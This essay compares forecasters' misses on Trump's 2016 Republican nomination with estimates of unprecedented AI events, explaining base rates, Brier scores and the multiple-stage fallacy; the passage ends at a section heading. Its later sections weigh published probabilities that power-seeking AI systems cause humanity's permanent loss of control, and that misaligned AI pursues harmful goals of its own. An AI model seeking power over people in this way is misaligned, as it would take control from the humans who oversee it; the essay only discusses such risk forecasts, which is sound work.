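# Forecasters' misses on the 2016 Republican nomination and what they teach about predicting unprecedented AI events

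## What was forecast in 2015 and 2016, and what happened

Donald Trump, a New York property developer and reality-television star who had never held public office, announced a run for US president in June 2015. He secured the Republican nomination in May 2016 and won the general election that November. Few professional election forecasters expected him to win the nomination. Data journalists, political scientists and newspaper columnists treated him as a long shot for months after he took the lead in the polls, and betting markets priced him as one through much of 2015.

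Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar problem when they estimate the odds of events that have never happened from records that are short or only loosely comparable. The 2016 nomination is a useful comparison because the forecasts are public and dated, the outcome is known, and many forecasters explained their reasoning at the time.

### How a party picks its nominee

A US party formally chooses its presidential candidate at a national convention, a meeting of delegates from every state in the summer before the election. By then, voters have almost always decided the nomination. *The Presidential Nominating Process and the National Party Conventions, 2016* (Congressional Research Service, 2015) describes the contest as a race to collect a majority of the delegates, with the convention ratifying the result. In 2016 the Republicans had 2,472 delegates, so a candidate needed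 1,237 to win the nomination.

States award delegates through primaries and caucuses. A primary is an ordinary election, usually run by the state. A caucus is a local meeting run by the party, often a few hours long on a weekday evening, where people declare their preference and elect delegates to the next level of party meetings. Iowa's caucuses and New Hampshire's primary come first.

When Trump announced his candidacy, the modern nomination system had been used in only eleven presidential elections. Until the 1970s, party bosses controlled blocs of delegates and bargained over them at the convention. After the chaotic Democratic convention of 1968, a commission rewrote that party's rules, starting with the 1972 election, and many Democratic and Republican state parties switched to primaries.

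Republican rules for 2016 required states voting in the first half of March to divide their delegates in some proportion to the vote, but from March 15 a state could give all of them to the winner. In a crowded field, a candidate with well under half the vote could then win all of a state's delegates.

The *invisible primary* is the year or so before voting begins, when candidates compete for endorsements, money and attention. The 2008 book *The Party Decides* set out a well-known political science theory about this period. According to lecture slides of the same name by Hans Noel, who co-wrote the book, the party uses the invisible primary to agree on a candidate, then helps that candidate win by sending signals to voters and supplying resources. In this theory, the party includes activists and allied groups as well as officials. Researchers can check whether the party has agreed by counting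 endorsements. Under the theory, an *outsider*, meaning a candidate without the backing of the party's office-holders and allied groups, has little chance of winning the nomination.

### The race and the forecasts

Trump announced his candidacy on June 16, 2015, and by mid-July he led all the major national polls. *Donald Trump is GOP frontrunner in a new CNN poll* (Reuters, in Fortune, 2015) reported a poll published on July 26 that had Trump at 18% and Jeb Bush, the former governor of Florida, at 15%. That lead was within the margin of error, but CNN did all the interviews after Trump disparaged Senator John McCain's war record, and Trump's support had still risen. Four days later, Quinnipiac University (2015) had Trump at 20%, Governor Scott Walker of Wisconsin at 13%, and Bush at 10%.

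Forecasters mostly disregarded these numbers. On July 16 Noel wrote that "Trump has literally no chance of winning", because party leaders hated him and had at least enough power to stop him. At the end of the month Cook Political Report's *Trump Conundrum* described the candidacy as "almost certainly destined to fail", though it predicted a gradual decline rather than a sudden collapse. On August 4 the political scientist James Campbell, in the University at Buffalo's *Trump’s authenticity is what’s making him popular, UB political scientist says* (2015), called a Trump nomination "extremely unlikely", also because the party establishment did not want him. Larry Sabato of the University of Virginia said that if Trump won, "everything we think we know about presidential nominations is wrong", according to Political Wire's *Bonus Quote of the Day* (2015).

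The best-remembered forecasts came from Nate Silver, founder of the data-journalism site FiveThirtyEight, who had called 49 of 50 states correctly in the 2008 general election and all 50 in 2012. In August 2015, according to The Week's *Nate Silver puts Clinton's odds of beating Trump at almost 80 percent*, Silver gave Trump a 2% chance of the nomination, which he calculated by multiplying Trump's chances of surviving six successive stages of the race. In September he gave 5%, as the business-school magazine Knowledge at Wharton later reported. In November, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he told the media to stop "freaking out" about Trump's polls and put the odds above zero but "(considerably) less than 20 percent". In early January, with Trump still leading, he gave 12 or 13%, according to Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big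 Data*.

Columnists were less careful. Common Dreams' *Pundits Will Pay No Price for Being Arrogantly Wrong About Trump* (2016) collects several of their predictions. In September 2015, Ross Douthat of the New York Times joked that everyone would feel silly when Marco Rubio, a senator from Florida, won every primary. David Brooks titled a December column "No, Donald Trump Won't Win". In October, Dana Milbank of the Washington Post promised to eat the page his column was printed on if Trump clinched the nomination. His stated reason, that "Americans are better than Trump", was a hope about voters and gave a forecaster nothing to measure. He ate the page in May 2016, in dumplings, falafel and other dishes, as shown in CBS News' *Washington Post columnist literally eats his words on Donald Trump*.

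The most detailed case against Trump's chances came late in the year from Al Tuchfarber, the founder of the Ohio Poll, in the newsletter Sabato's Crystal Ball. Polls of the same state disagreed widely. In Iowa, CNN had Trump at 33% and Monmouth University had him at 19%. Tuchfarber argued that the reason was turnout. CNN's sample implied that half a million Republicans would caucus, when about 120,000 had done so in 2008 and again in 2012, and Trump's supporters tended to stay home. After correcting for turnout, Tuchfarber put Trump's real support in the early states at 20 to 25%, with a ceiling of perhaps 30%, which was too low to win the winner-take-all states.

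Tuchfarber was right about Iowa, where Senator Ted Cruz of Texas won the caucuses on February 1, 2016 with 27.6% and Trump came second with 24.3%. But Tuchfarber was wrong about Trump's ceiling. Eight days after Iowa, Trump took 35.2% in New Hampshire, more than double the share of the runner-up, Governor John Kasich of Ohio. He won South Carolina and Nevada, then seven of the eleven states that voted on March 1. Bush had left the race in February. On March 15, the first day of winner-take-all voting, Trump won five of six contests, and Rubio withdrew after losing Florida. Cruz won Wisconsin in April and for a few weeks could still hope to deny Trump a majority. Then Trump won New York and five more north-eastern states, and on May 3 he took 53% of the vote in Indiana and all 57 of its delegates. Cruz withdrew that night and Kasich the next day. Trump passed 1,237 delegates on May 26 and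 finished with 1,441, or 58% of the delegates with 45% of the votes.

### What the forecasters were relying on

Most of these forecasts relied on a *reference class*, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable to the case at hand. The *base rate* is how often the outcome occurred within that set. For example, a good first estimate of whether a restaurant will survive its first year is the share of similar restaurants that did, which can then be adjusted for details such as the quality of its food. *Base-rate neglect* is giving too little weight to the base rate when judging a single case. Someone who saw Trump at 20% in July 2015 and concluded that he was the likely nominee could have been accused of it, since early poll leaders often fade.

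The usual reference class for Trump was early leaders who went on to lose the nomination. WHYY's *Fear not, Trump will still crash and burn in the ’16 primaries* listed Rudy Giuliani, who led the Republicans a year before the 2008 election, Howard Dean, who led the Democrats a year before 2004, and Rick Perry, the Republican favourite in the early autumn of 2011. This list cannot supply a base rate because it leaves out the early leaders who won.

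Sam Wang (2016), a Princeton neuroscientist who analyses polls, did a count of that kind in late January. All six past Republican front-runners who had polled above 40% at that stage had won the nomination, and Trump had just reached 41% in an ABC poll. Six cases is a small sample, and Trump did not qualify until that month, so the count could not have helped forecasters in August. Still, two reference classes that both looked sensible led to nearly opposite forecasts for Trump.

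The agreement among forecasters also looked like stronger evidence than it was. An *elite consensus* is a view shared by insiders and commentators who draw on the same sources, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. In July, writers at Cook Political Report observed that few if any experienced Republican professionals or political reporters thought Trump could win. Gelman and Azari (2017), in *19 Things We Learned from the 2016 Election*, thought the prestige of the *Party Decides* theory was one reason Silver and others dismissed Trump so quickly, and admitted that they had been tempted to do the same. A reader who counts thirty commentators relying on one theory as thirty separate opinions will be far too confident. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, listed several commentators who had departed from the consensus and taken Trump seriously,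 including the political scientist Norm Ornstein and the economist Paul Krugman.

Another error is *underreaction*, moving a forecast too little when new evidence arrives. Silver's move from 2% to 12% over five months was nearly a sevenfold change in the odds, from 49 to 1 against to about 7 to 1 against. Whether that was enough depends on how much those months of polls should have counted. Wang, using polls alone, had Trump as the likely nominee by the end of January, and by that standard Silver moved much too slowly. Sabato's Crystal Ball was similarly reluctant in a later piece, published before the voting. Its writers conceded that they had underestimated Trump but still declined to treat him as the inevitable nominee. They had a legitimate reason, since nobody yet knew how many of his supporters would vote.

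### What one missed forecast can show

Someone who gives a 10% chance to each of fifty events should expect about five of them to happen, and would be a poor forecaster if none did. So Trump's nomination does not by itself make 2%, 5%, or 12% the wrong forecast.

Barbara Mellers, a Wharton professor who has run large forecasting tournaments, made this argument in Knowledge at Wharton in the spring of 2016, before the race was over. She said an outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. By that standard, Noel's "literally no chance" was wrong if he meant it literally, and none of Silver's forecasts were. Her colleague Philip Tetlock agreed that a miss did not make Silver a bad forecaster, but added that Silver would accept that he had underestimated Trump.

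Mellers is right about proof, but an outcome can favour one forecast over another without refuting either. Suppose two people had made forecasts on the same day, one giving Trump 2% and the other 12%. The second put six times as much probability on what happened (0.12 ÷ 0.02 = 6), so Trump's win favours the 12% forecaster by six to one. If you had thought the two equally likely to be the better judge of the race, you should now be about 86% confident that it was the 12% forecaster. If you had trusted the 2% forecaster ten times as much, perhaps because of a long record, you should still favour the 2% forecaster, but only by ten to six.

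Had Trump lost, the evidence would have favored 2% over 12%, but much more weakly, by 0.98 ÷ 0.88, or about 1.1 to one. It would take about seventeen losses by similar long shots to offset the evidence from one win. A forecaster who dismisses unlikely events can therefore be right many times in a row, and that record would be very little evidence about whether the right figure was 2% or 12%.

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the *Brier score*. It is the squared difference between the probability given to an event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. (Some tournaments add the matching score for the event not happening, which doubles every figure.) The 2% forecast scores (0.02 − 1)² = 0.96, and the 12% forecast scores (0.12 − 1)² = 0.77.

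| Chance given to Trump | Score after the win | Score if Trump had lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.0000 |
| 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.0025 |
| 12% | 0.77 | 0.0144 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.2500 |

Both long-shot forecasts score badly here, and a forecast of 50% would have beaten them easily, which is a good reason not to judge forecasters on one event. Over many similar cases, the 12% forecaster gets the better average score if more than 7% of such candidates win, 7% being the midpoint between the two forecasts, and the 2% forecaster does better if fewer win. The two forecasters disagree about how often a candidate in Trump's position in August 2015 would go on to win, and one race cannot settle that.

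Forecasts are best compared with others from the same date. Silver gave Trump a 2% chance in August and 12 or 13% in January, when he had five more months of polls. The 2% should be compared with what a sounder method would have given in August, which Silver later put at 10 to 12%. Wang suspected that the new figure was just high enough to reduce the embarrassment, and doubted that Silver would have revised anything had Trump lost.

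### Two kinds of AI event

Whether the nomination was unprecedented depends on how it is described. A writer at the Princeton Election Consortium, Wang's site, judged Trump's position in the polls to be as strong as that of George W. Bush or Al Gore in 2000, and both of them won their nominations. Unlike past nominees, though, Trump did not have the national party behind him. Forecasters had to decide whether to give more weight to his ordinary polling lead or to how unusual he was as a candidate.

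The first kind of AI event to compare with this is a *capability jump*, a rise in what AI systems can do that is much larger than the earlier trend implied. Every record score is new by definition, so forecasters learn almost nothing from that novelty, but the size of the increase can be rare. Forecasters have more data here than students of nominations did, because researchers have measured AI systems on many tests over many years, and other technologies also have long records.

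Political reactions to AI, such as a government halting a type of training, a treaty, or an election decided by the issue, are the other kind. Governments have restricted dangerous technologies before, so there are past cases to count, but none of those technologies was AI. People will disagree about which cases are close enough, much like the argument over whether Trump belonged with Giuliani or with Bush. The people who will decide the outcome can also read the forecasts and may act differently because of them, which was true of the nomination but is not true of a test score.

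## Arguments that multiply a chain of steps

Forecasters who cannot settle on a reference class often break the event into parts. A *multiple-stage argument* lists the steps an outcome requires, gives each a probability, and multiplies the probabilities. In August 2015, Silver used this method to put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 2%, and some of the lowest odds given for advanced AI also come from it.

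People tend to overestimate the chance that every event in a chain will happen, because they start from the chance of a single step and adjust too little. Ten steps at 90% each have only a 35% chance of all happening, which is lower than most people would guess. Multiplying protects a forecaster from that mistake, but it can easily produce an estimate that is too low, as Silver's was.

### The six stages of doom

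In the article "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", Silver named six tests that Trump would have to survive and gave him an even chance at each. The last column below shows the implied chance that Trump would win the nomination once he had passed each stage.

| Stage | What Trump had to do | Chance of surviving this far | Implied chance of the nomination from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-for-all | Hold attention in a crowded field | 50% | 3% |
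| Heightened scrutiny | Keep his support once voters looked at him closely | 25% | 6% |
| Iowa and New Hampshire | Do well in the first two contests | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Winnowing | Stay ahead as weaker candidates dropped out | 6% | 25% |
| Delegate accumulation | Collect delegates through the spring | 3% | 50% |
| Endgame | Withstand a last effort by party leaders to stop him | 1.6% | 100% |

The result depends as much on the number of stages as on the 50% chance assigned to each. Four stages would have given 6%, and eight would have given 0.4%. The statistics teacher Peter Bruce called the choice of six arbitrary in Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* He added that two possible outcomes aren't necessarily equally likely.

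Silver had a reason to expect trouble at the scrutiny stage. In *How Trump conquered the Republican Party*, Silver (2026) recalls that insurgents such as Herman Cain, Rick Santorum and Newt Gingrich had surged in the polls in the 2012 race and then faded. But the same expectation, that Republicans would eventually turn against an outsider, could also justify low odds at nearly every later stage. A forecaster who lowers the odds six times because of that one belief is treating it as six separate obstacles.

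*A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) applies the same reasoning to the rest of the field. Each of the seventeen Republican candidates had to pass the same six stages, which included holding attention, withstanding scrutiny, doing well early and collecting delegates. At 50% a stage, each had less than a 2% chance of the nomination. Together they had about 27%, which left a 73% chance that nobody would win, although someone had to. An equal split among the seventeen would have given Trump 6%, and he was leading the polls.

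Silver could have avoided the contradiction by giving Trump's rivals better odds. If Trump had a 50% chance at each stage, sixteen equally strong rivals would each have needed about 63% for the candidates' chances to total 100%. It wasn't absurd to believe this about an outsider in August 2015, but it is a specific claim about Trump's weakness, and 50% looks like a default chosen without making any such claim.

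Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, named the error the *multiple-stage fallacy* in a Facebook post in March 2016. By then, Trump had passed four of the six stages. By Silver's numbers, he had a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

Yudkowsky's main objection was about *conditional probability*, the chance of one event given that another has happened. The estimate for stage five should be the chance that Trump collects the delegates if he has already survived the first four stages. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had instead imagined Trump as he seemed in August trying to collect delegates the following spring. The rule is hard to apply even for someone who knows it, because imagining a surprise changes your mind much less than experiencing one.

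Yudkowsky also thought that people avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%. A 74% chance of passing both remaining stages implies roughly 90% for one and 80% for the other, and without the market those figures would have sounded overconfident. A forecaster who never goes above 60% or 70% for a step can make any event look unlikely by adding steps, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to add them.

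Yudkowsky's remaining objection was that a list of required steps leaves out other routes to the same result, though he did not think this mattered much in Silver's case. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, however, doubted that failing a single stage would end a candidacy, and Trump lost Iowa but recovered eight days later. He also won a majority of delegates before the convention, so the endgame in which party leaders might have blocked him never happened.

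The comparison between 25% and 74% is fair, but it shows less than it seems to. Silver's August figure had to account for every way Trump might pass the first four stages, including narrowly, and he passed them comfortably. The comparison also doesn't show that Trump was likely to win when Silver wrote. Combining Silver's even odds for each of the first four stages with the market's 74% for the last two gives 4.6%, which is about three times Silver's answer but still unlikely.

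### Why passing one stage changes the next

Suppose a large group of candidates all look the same in August, but half are strong and half are weak. A strong candidate passes each stage with probability 0.9 and a weak one with probability 0.1. Averaged over the whole group, the chance of passing any given stage is 50% (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5). Multiplying six of these 50% chances gives 1.6%, as it did in Silver's estimate.

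The true share that passes all six stages is about 27% (0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶). Nearly all the weak candidates fail early, so almost all the candidates who reach the later stages are strong.

| Stage | Chance of passing, for the whole group | Chance of passing, for those who passed every earlier stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% |
| 4 | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 90% |
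| 6 | 50% | 90% |
| All six, multiplied | 1.6% | 27% |

A candidate who has passed four stages has about an 81% chance of passing the last two. That is close to the chance the market gave Trump in March 2016, although the model's numbers are only illustrative. If the two types instead have a 70% and a 30% chance of passing each stage, the share that passes all six falls to 6%, and the chance of passing the last two after four passes is 48%. Both are still well above the 1.6% and 25% that multiplying halves would give.

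The model also shows how a low forecast in August and a high one in March could both have been right. If only one candidate in ten is strong, about 5% of the group will pass all six stages, but anyone who has passed four has an 81% chance of finishing. So Silver's method can be faulted even if Trump was not a likely winner from the start. Its clearest failure was in the chances it implied for him as he kept passing stages.

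In this model, passing a stage only reveals how strong a candidate already was. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam point out that winning also creates momentum that helps a candidate win again, which would make the stages even more dependent on one another.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

The best-known AI estimate of this type is in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders wrote for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The contest set a high bar, which they called transformative AGI, of roughly AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They listed ten steps toward it and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded.

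| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electric power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
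| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| Caution prompted by AI itself does not delay it | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is almost bound to produce low odds, but they thought theirs had avoided the usual errors. Their 46% estimate for chips and power was well above what they would have given without assuming the earlier steps had succeeded, because a world close to transformative AGI would build factories much faster. Assuming those steps also led them to increase their estimates of the risks of war and regulation. They kept the steps general to avoid ruling out other technical routes, and invited readers to substitute their own numbers. Ten steps must average about 79%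 each to give a combined probability of 10%, and theirs averaged 58%.

Critics in the paper's online discussion thought many of the steps were not separate events. Better algorithms need less computing power, and more computing power makes weaker algorithms good enough. A cleverer AI can also manage with cruder robots. One critic compared the method to asking whether the sum of five random quantities will be above its average, then multiplying the 50% chances that each quantity is above its own average. That gives 3%, but the answer is 50%, because a high value for one quantity can make up for a low value for another. Using conditional probabilities doesn't help if the outcome never required all five to be high.

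Another critic noticed that the list has five ways for progress to be derailed and none for it to speed up unexpectedly, and added three: an international race, an expensive early AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that greatly increases funding for the field. Giving each a 5% chance raises the total from 0.4% to about 14%. The critic conceded that bringing a distant technology forward by decades may be much harder than delaying a near one, but even at 1% each the total would be about 3%. Sanders replied that including such events was very reasonable and gives much higher numbers.

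The paper was careful about conditioning, but it also had lapses. Much of the risk in the war step came from a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. But that step assumes chip production has already grown massively, so Taiwan would probably matter less. Sanders accepted that the paper's odds might have been too closely tied to where factories are today.

Sanders did not concede the general charge. He said that their conditional and unconditional numbers did differ, and asked critics to name any routes missing from the paper. He also thought the low total came from modesty about each step, since none of the ten was certain. Yudkowsky's complaint about middling numbers applies to this defence. Uncertainty about ten steps justifies middling numbers only if the doubts are separate, and here many of them depend on one question, which is how much early AI will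 speed up the work of building better AI. Sanders and his main critic agreed that this was their largest disagreement.

In late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, so the software steps deserve much higher numbers than 60% and 40%. The cost step probably deserves a higher number too. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander reviewed related forecasts that estimated when AI would arrive by comparing its computing needs with biological benchmarks such as the brain. A 2023 update of those forecasts had a median date of 2043, and Alexander now thinks even that is somewhat late. He also found that progress in algorithms had worked like a multiplier on computing power, which supports the critics who wanted to treat the two as one quantity.

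There is less evidence so far that the steps involving robots, factories, power plants and politics will be met. For illustration, raising the two software steps to 95% and the cost step to 60%, with the other seven unchanged, takes the total from 0.4% to 5.6%. The later steps should rise too, because Sanders had argued that wars and depressions matter most if transformative AGI would only just arrive by 2043. With several years to spare, a delay is less likely to push it past that date. If the combined probability of avoiding all five kinds of derailment rises from 38% to 70%, the total passes 10%. Good news about software early in the chain therefore raises the odds of the later steps, much as Trump's early survival raised his odds later in the race. None of this shows that the paper's bar will be met by 2043, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves gave 41% for 2100.

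### Carlsmith's six premises

Several people have assigned probabilities to the same chain of steps for a different question, so comparing their answers can show how much the chain's structure affects the result. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates how likely it is that AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe, such as humanity's permanent loss of control, by 2070. Carlsmith first circulated the argument in 2021 with six premises, whose probabilities multiplied to 5%.

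In 2023 a group of *superforecasters*, people selected for top accuracy in scored forecasting tournaments, gave their own probabilities for the premises, which Carlsmith reported in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The forecaster Eli Lifland had already given his in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Lifland |
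|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can build the relevant AI by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it useful | 40% | 58% | 75% |
| Some systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 25% | 90% |
| Humanity loses power entirely | 40% | 5% | 80% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 95% |
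| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 30% |

Lifland's total is about 150 times the superforecasters', so multiplying six premises does not have to give a low answer. The table also shows where people disagree, which a single overall number would not. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and far less about the last three. Carlsmith noted that part of the gap on the final premise is about ethics more than prediction.

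When the superforecasters estimated the probability of the whole catastrophe directly, they gave 1%, about five times the product of their premises. Some of that gap could come from the correlation between people's answers. Among earlier reviewers of Carlsmith's report, those who gave a high number to one premise tended to give high numbers to the others, and 13 of the 15 correlations between pairs of premises were positive. This is weak evidence, because the sample is small and the pairs overlap, but it fits the pattern of the two kinds of candidate above, with reviewers in place of candidates. If half of a group gives 90% to each of six steps and the other half gives 10%, the average answer at each step is 50%, and multiplying the six averages gives 1.6%. Multiplying each person's own answers first and then averaging the results gives 27%.

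Correlated answers across people suggest that a general outlook, such as a view of how often new technologies cause sudden disasters, influences several answers. They do not prove that any one reviewer conditioned badly on the earlier premises. But someone with a calm outlook who imagines the first four premises coming true should start to doubt that outlook too, which is hard to do on demand.

Carlsmith accepted much of this. His report says that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, and that its totals are lower bounds because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises. He later put his overall estimate above 10%. The AI researcher Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, had called 5% much too low. Soares prefers to treat AI risk as a set of alternative dangers, any one of which is enough to cause a catastrophe,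 as *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains. Carlsmith answered in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that refusing to split a claim into parts can hide how many things have to be true. He added an appendix that makes the argument with fewer premises. This is a sensible test, because if merging steps changes the answer a lot, the number of steps is affecting it.

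### When multiplying steps is sound

Yudkowsky advised against ever using the method. The blogger Jeff Kaufman disagreed in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky had used Kaufman's estimate of the odds for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) as his worst example. Kaufman wrote that his numbers had been conditional from the start. For instance, he thought it unlikely that simulating a revived brain would be too expensive, because a world where the earlier steps had succeeded would have very cheap computers. He admitted that imagining such worlds is hard and called this a real weakness of the method. But he thought two examples were too few to establish a fallacy, and one of them, cryonics, has no outcome yet.

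Kaufman's best example of this method working is the conversion funnel, which online businesses use to predict sales. A company estimates what share of visitors will click on a product, what share of those will start an order, and what share of those will pay. Multiplying the three rates usually gives a decent forecast. This works because the company measures each rate only among people who completed the previous step, so nobody has to imagine what those people are like. Silver had no such measurements for candidates with Trump's profile who had survived four stages, and AI forecasters have none for worlds that are halfway to transformative AGI.

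A more recent dispute shows how hard this conditioning is to do by hand. The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog multiplied five stages to reach a 2.6% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with harmful goals of its own. He said he was explicitly conditioning each stage on the earlier ones, and that his case was unlike Silver's, where passing the early stages made the later ones likely. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that telling yourself you are conditioning does not mean you have done it.

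Two of the five numbers support Harms. Bentham's Bulldog gave a 70% chance that ordinary training makes advanced AI safe, and a 70% chance that other methods succeed if it doesn't. But if ordinary training fails, the problem is probably harder than he first thought, so the other methods should look less promising. Lowering the second figure to 40% doubles the total to 5.2%.

Multiplying a chain of steps can also make an event look too likely, if the forecaster splits up the event's absence instead of the event itself. Harms imagines someone who splits humanity's survival into a hundred separate years and gives each a cautious-sounding 99%. The product is a 37% chance of surviving the century, and so a 63% chance of disaster, without any evidence of danger in any particular year. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* warns that listing alternative routes to an event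 can inflate a forecast in a similar way. Ten independent routes at 10% each give a 65% chance that at least one happens, and a person can always think of a few more routes.

Forecasts of political reactions to AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. A US treaty on AI needs foreign governments to agree, a president to support it and two-thirds of the Senate to approve it. A forecaster can safely include the Senate vote as a step because the Constitution requires it. But the forecaster has to estimate the chance that the Senate approves a treaty the president has already chosen to submit, which is much higher than the chance for a treaty in general. If the question is whether the US government will restrict AI training at all, a treaty is only one route, because Congress could pass an ordinary law or an agency could use powers it already has. A forecaster who answers the broader question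 with the treaty's odds will greatly underestimate the chance of restrictions.

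## Records of past nominations

Past nominations led forecasters to expect that Republicans would turn against an outsider, and many of them relied on the book *The Party Decides* for their reading of that history.

### How the book measured party support

Marty Cohen, David Karol, Hans Noel and John Zaller wrote *The Party Decides* against a common view that the reforms of the 1970s had taken nominations away from parties. To test their claim that insiders had regained control, they needed a measure of agreement among insiders. *Polls or Pols?* (Karol, Noel and colleagues, 2003) describes an early version. The researchers searched newspapers, political magazines and news wires for every public endorsement made before the Iowa caucuses, and found 300 to 400 in a typical contest. Some endorsements mattered more than others. In 2000, for example, Bill Clinton endorsed Al Gore, while the basketball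 player Michael Jordan endorsed Gore's rival Bill Bradley. The researchers therefore sorted endorsers into categories, such as state legislator or celebrity, and asked knowledgeable coders to rate the importance of each category. A candidate's score was a weighted share of all the endorsements in that contest. *The activists decide* (Noel, 2018) notes that almost none of the book's findings depend on the weights.

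In contested nominations from 1980 to 2000, candidates' share of delegates had a correlation of 0.89 with their share of endorsements and 0.93 with their standing in the last Gallup poll before Iowa. Endorsers might have been following the polls, so the researchers looked at how each measure changed after the other had moved. They estimated that endorsements influenced polls about three times as much as polls influenced endorsements.

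That estimate supported the book's main claim, and a political science blog soon presented it in a simpler form. The Monkey Cage's *Why Endorsements Matter in Presidential Nominations* (2007) said that endorsements predicted delegates better than polls, money or media coverage. Cohen, Karol and colleagues (2008) were more careful in *Political Parties in Rough Weather*, calling their data "fragile" because they had measured small changes between only two points in time.

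The argument rested on nine contested nominations. In eight of them, insiders united behind one candidate before Iowa, and that candidate won. In the ninth, the 1988 Democratic race, Michael Dukakis won with only a weak lead in endorsements. In the 1970s, insiders united in two of three contested nominations, but only one of their favourites, President Gerald Ford, won. George McGovern in 1972 and Jimmy Carter in 1976 both took the Democratic nomination with almost no support from party officials. Cohen and colleagues attributed this to rivals who did not yet understand the new rules and skipped important early states. By 1980, they argued, every serious candidate knew to compete everywhere, so the candidate with the most backing tended to win.

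They also admitted to some luck. Gary Hart, a senator whom labor unions opposed, led the early polls for the 1988 Democratic nomination until a personal scandal forced him out. They wrote that he might otherwise have won, which would have undermined their claim that parties can block candidates they do not want.

### From nine contests to near certainty

Nine wins in nine contests do not justify a forecast of 100%. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way to allow for a short record, now called the *rule of succession*. After s successes in n trials, the estimated chance of success on the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Here, the rule gives the next endorsement leader a 10/11 chance of winning, or about 91%. The other 9% covers every kind of upset, including a win by a rival insider.

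By 2015 the record was also longer and less impressive. Noel's later endorsement charts cover thirteen contests from 1980 to 2012, and he names four in which the party did not unite.

| Party before Iowa | Contests, 1980–2012 | Endorsement leader won |
|---|---|---|
| United behind one candidate | 9 | 9 |
| Divided | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 10 |

Dukakis was the only leader of a divided party who won. Howard Dean led in endorsements in 2004 and collapsed in Iowa. Hillary Clinton led in 2008 and lost to Barack Obama. The charts list Rudy Giuliani first among Republicans that year, and he lost to John McCain. Overall, the leader won ten of thirteen nominations, which gives a 73% chance by Laplace's rule. Leaders of united parties won every time, which gives 91%, but a forecaster can use that number only if they know that the party will unite.

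In *Making the once invisible primary more visible* (January 2015), Cohen wrote that the candidate with the most elite endorsements had won "every single time" from 1980 to 2000, and told readers to expect the same kind of candidate to win in 2016. His historical claim was accurate for the years he chose, but all three failures of this pattern came later.

Cohen and colleagues had been more doubtful in their 2008 article, which they finished a few days before that year's Iowa caucuses. Three difficult nominations had followed nine easy ones, and they could not tell whether the parties had been unlucky or had been weakened by cable news and the internet. McCain was a war hero and strong campaigner whom many leading Republicans detested. Cohen and colleagues' best evidence that parties still mattered was that he had slipped in the polls, as their theory predicted, but he won the nomination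 a few months later.

Little of this doubt reached people who used the theory in 2015. The Economist called the book the most influential political science work in recent memory, a tribute Noel later included in his slides. Azari recalls in *Signs of the Trump Times* that many political scientists relied on the book when they confidently told friends and blog readers that Trump would never come close. They expected party leaders to settle on Bush, Walker or Rubio. According to a list of predictions compiled by Gizmodo, Katherine Miller of BuzzFeed gave Trump a 0% chance on a FiveThirtyEight podcast on August 5, 2015, below Silver's 2%, and Silver's colleague Harry Enten gave him minus 10%. Enten was obviously joking, but his answer shows how settled the question seemed. Some commentators later suspected that Republican leaders had read the same analyses and decided they had no need to act.

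Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* criticises forecasters for treating an open question in political science as settled. Silver came to a similar view, telling WNYC that the period from 1980 to 2012 sounds long but contains only one election every four years.

### When party leaders do not unite

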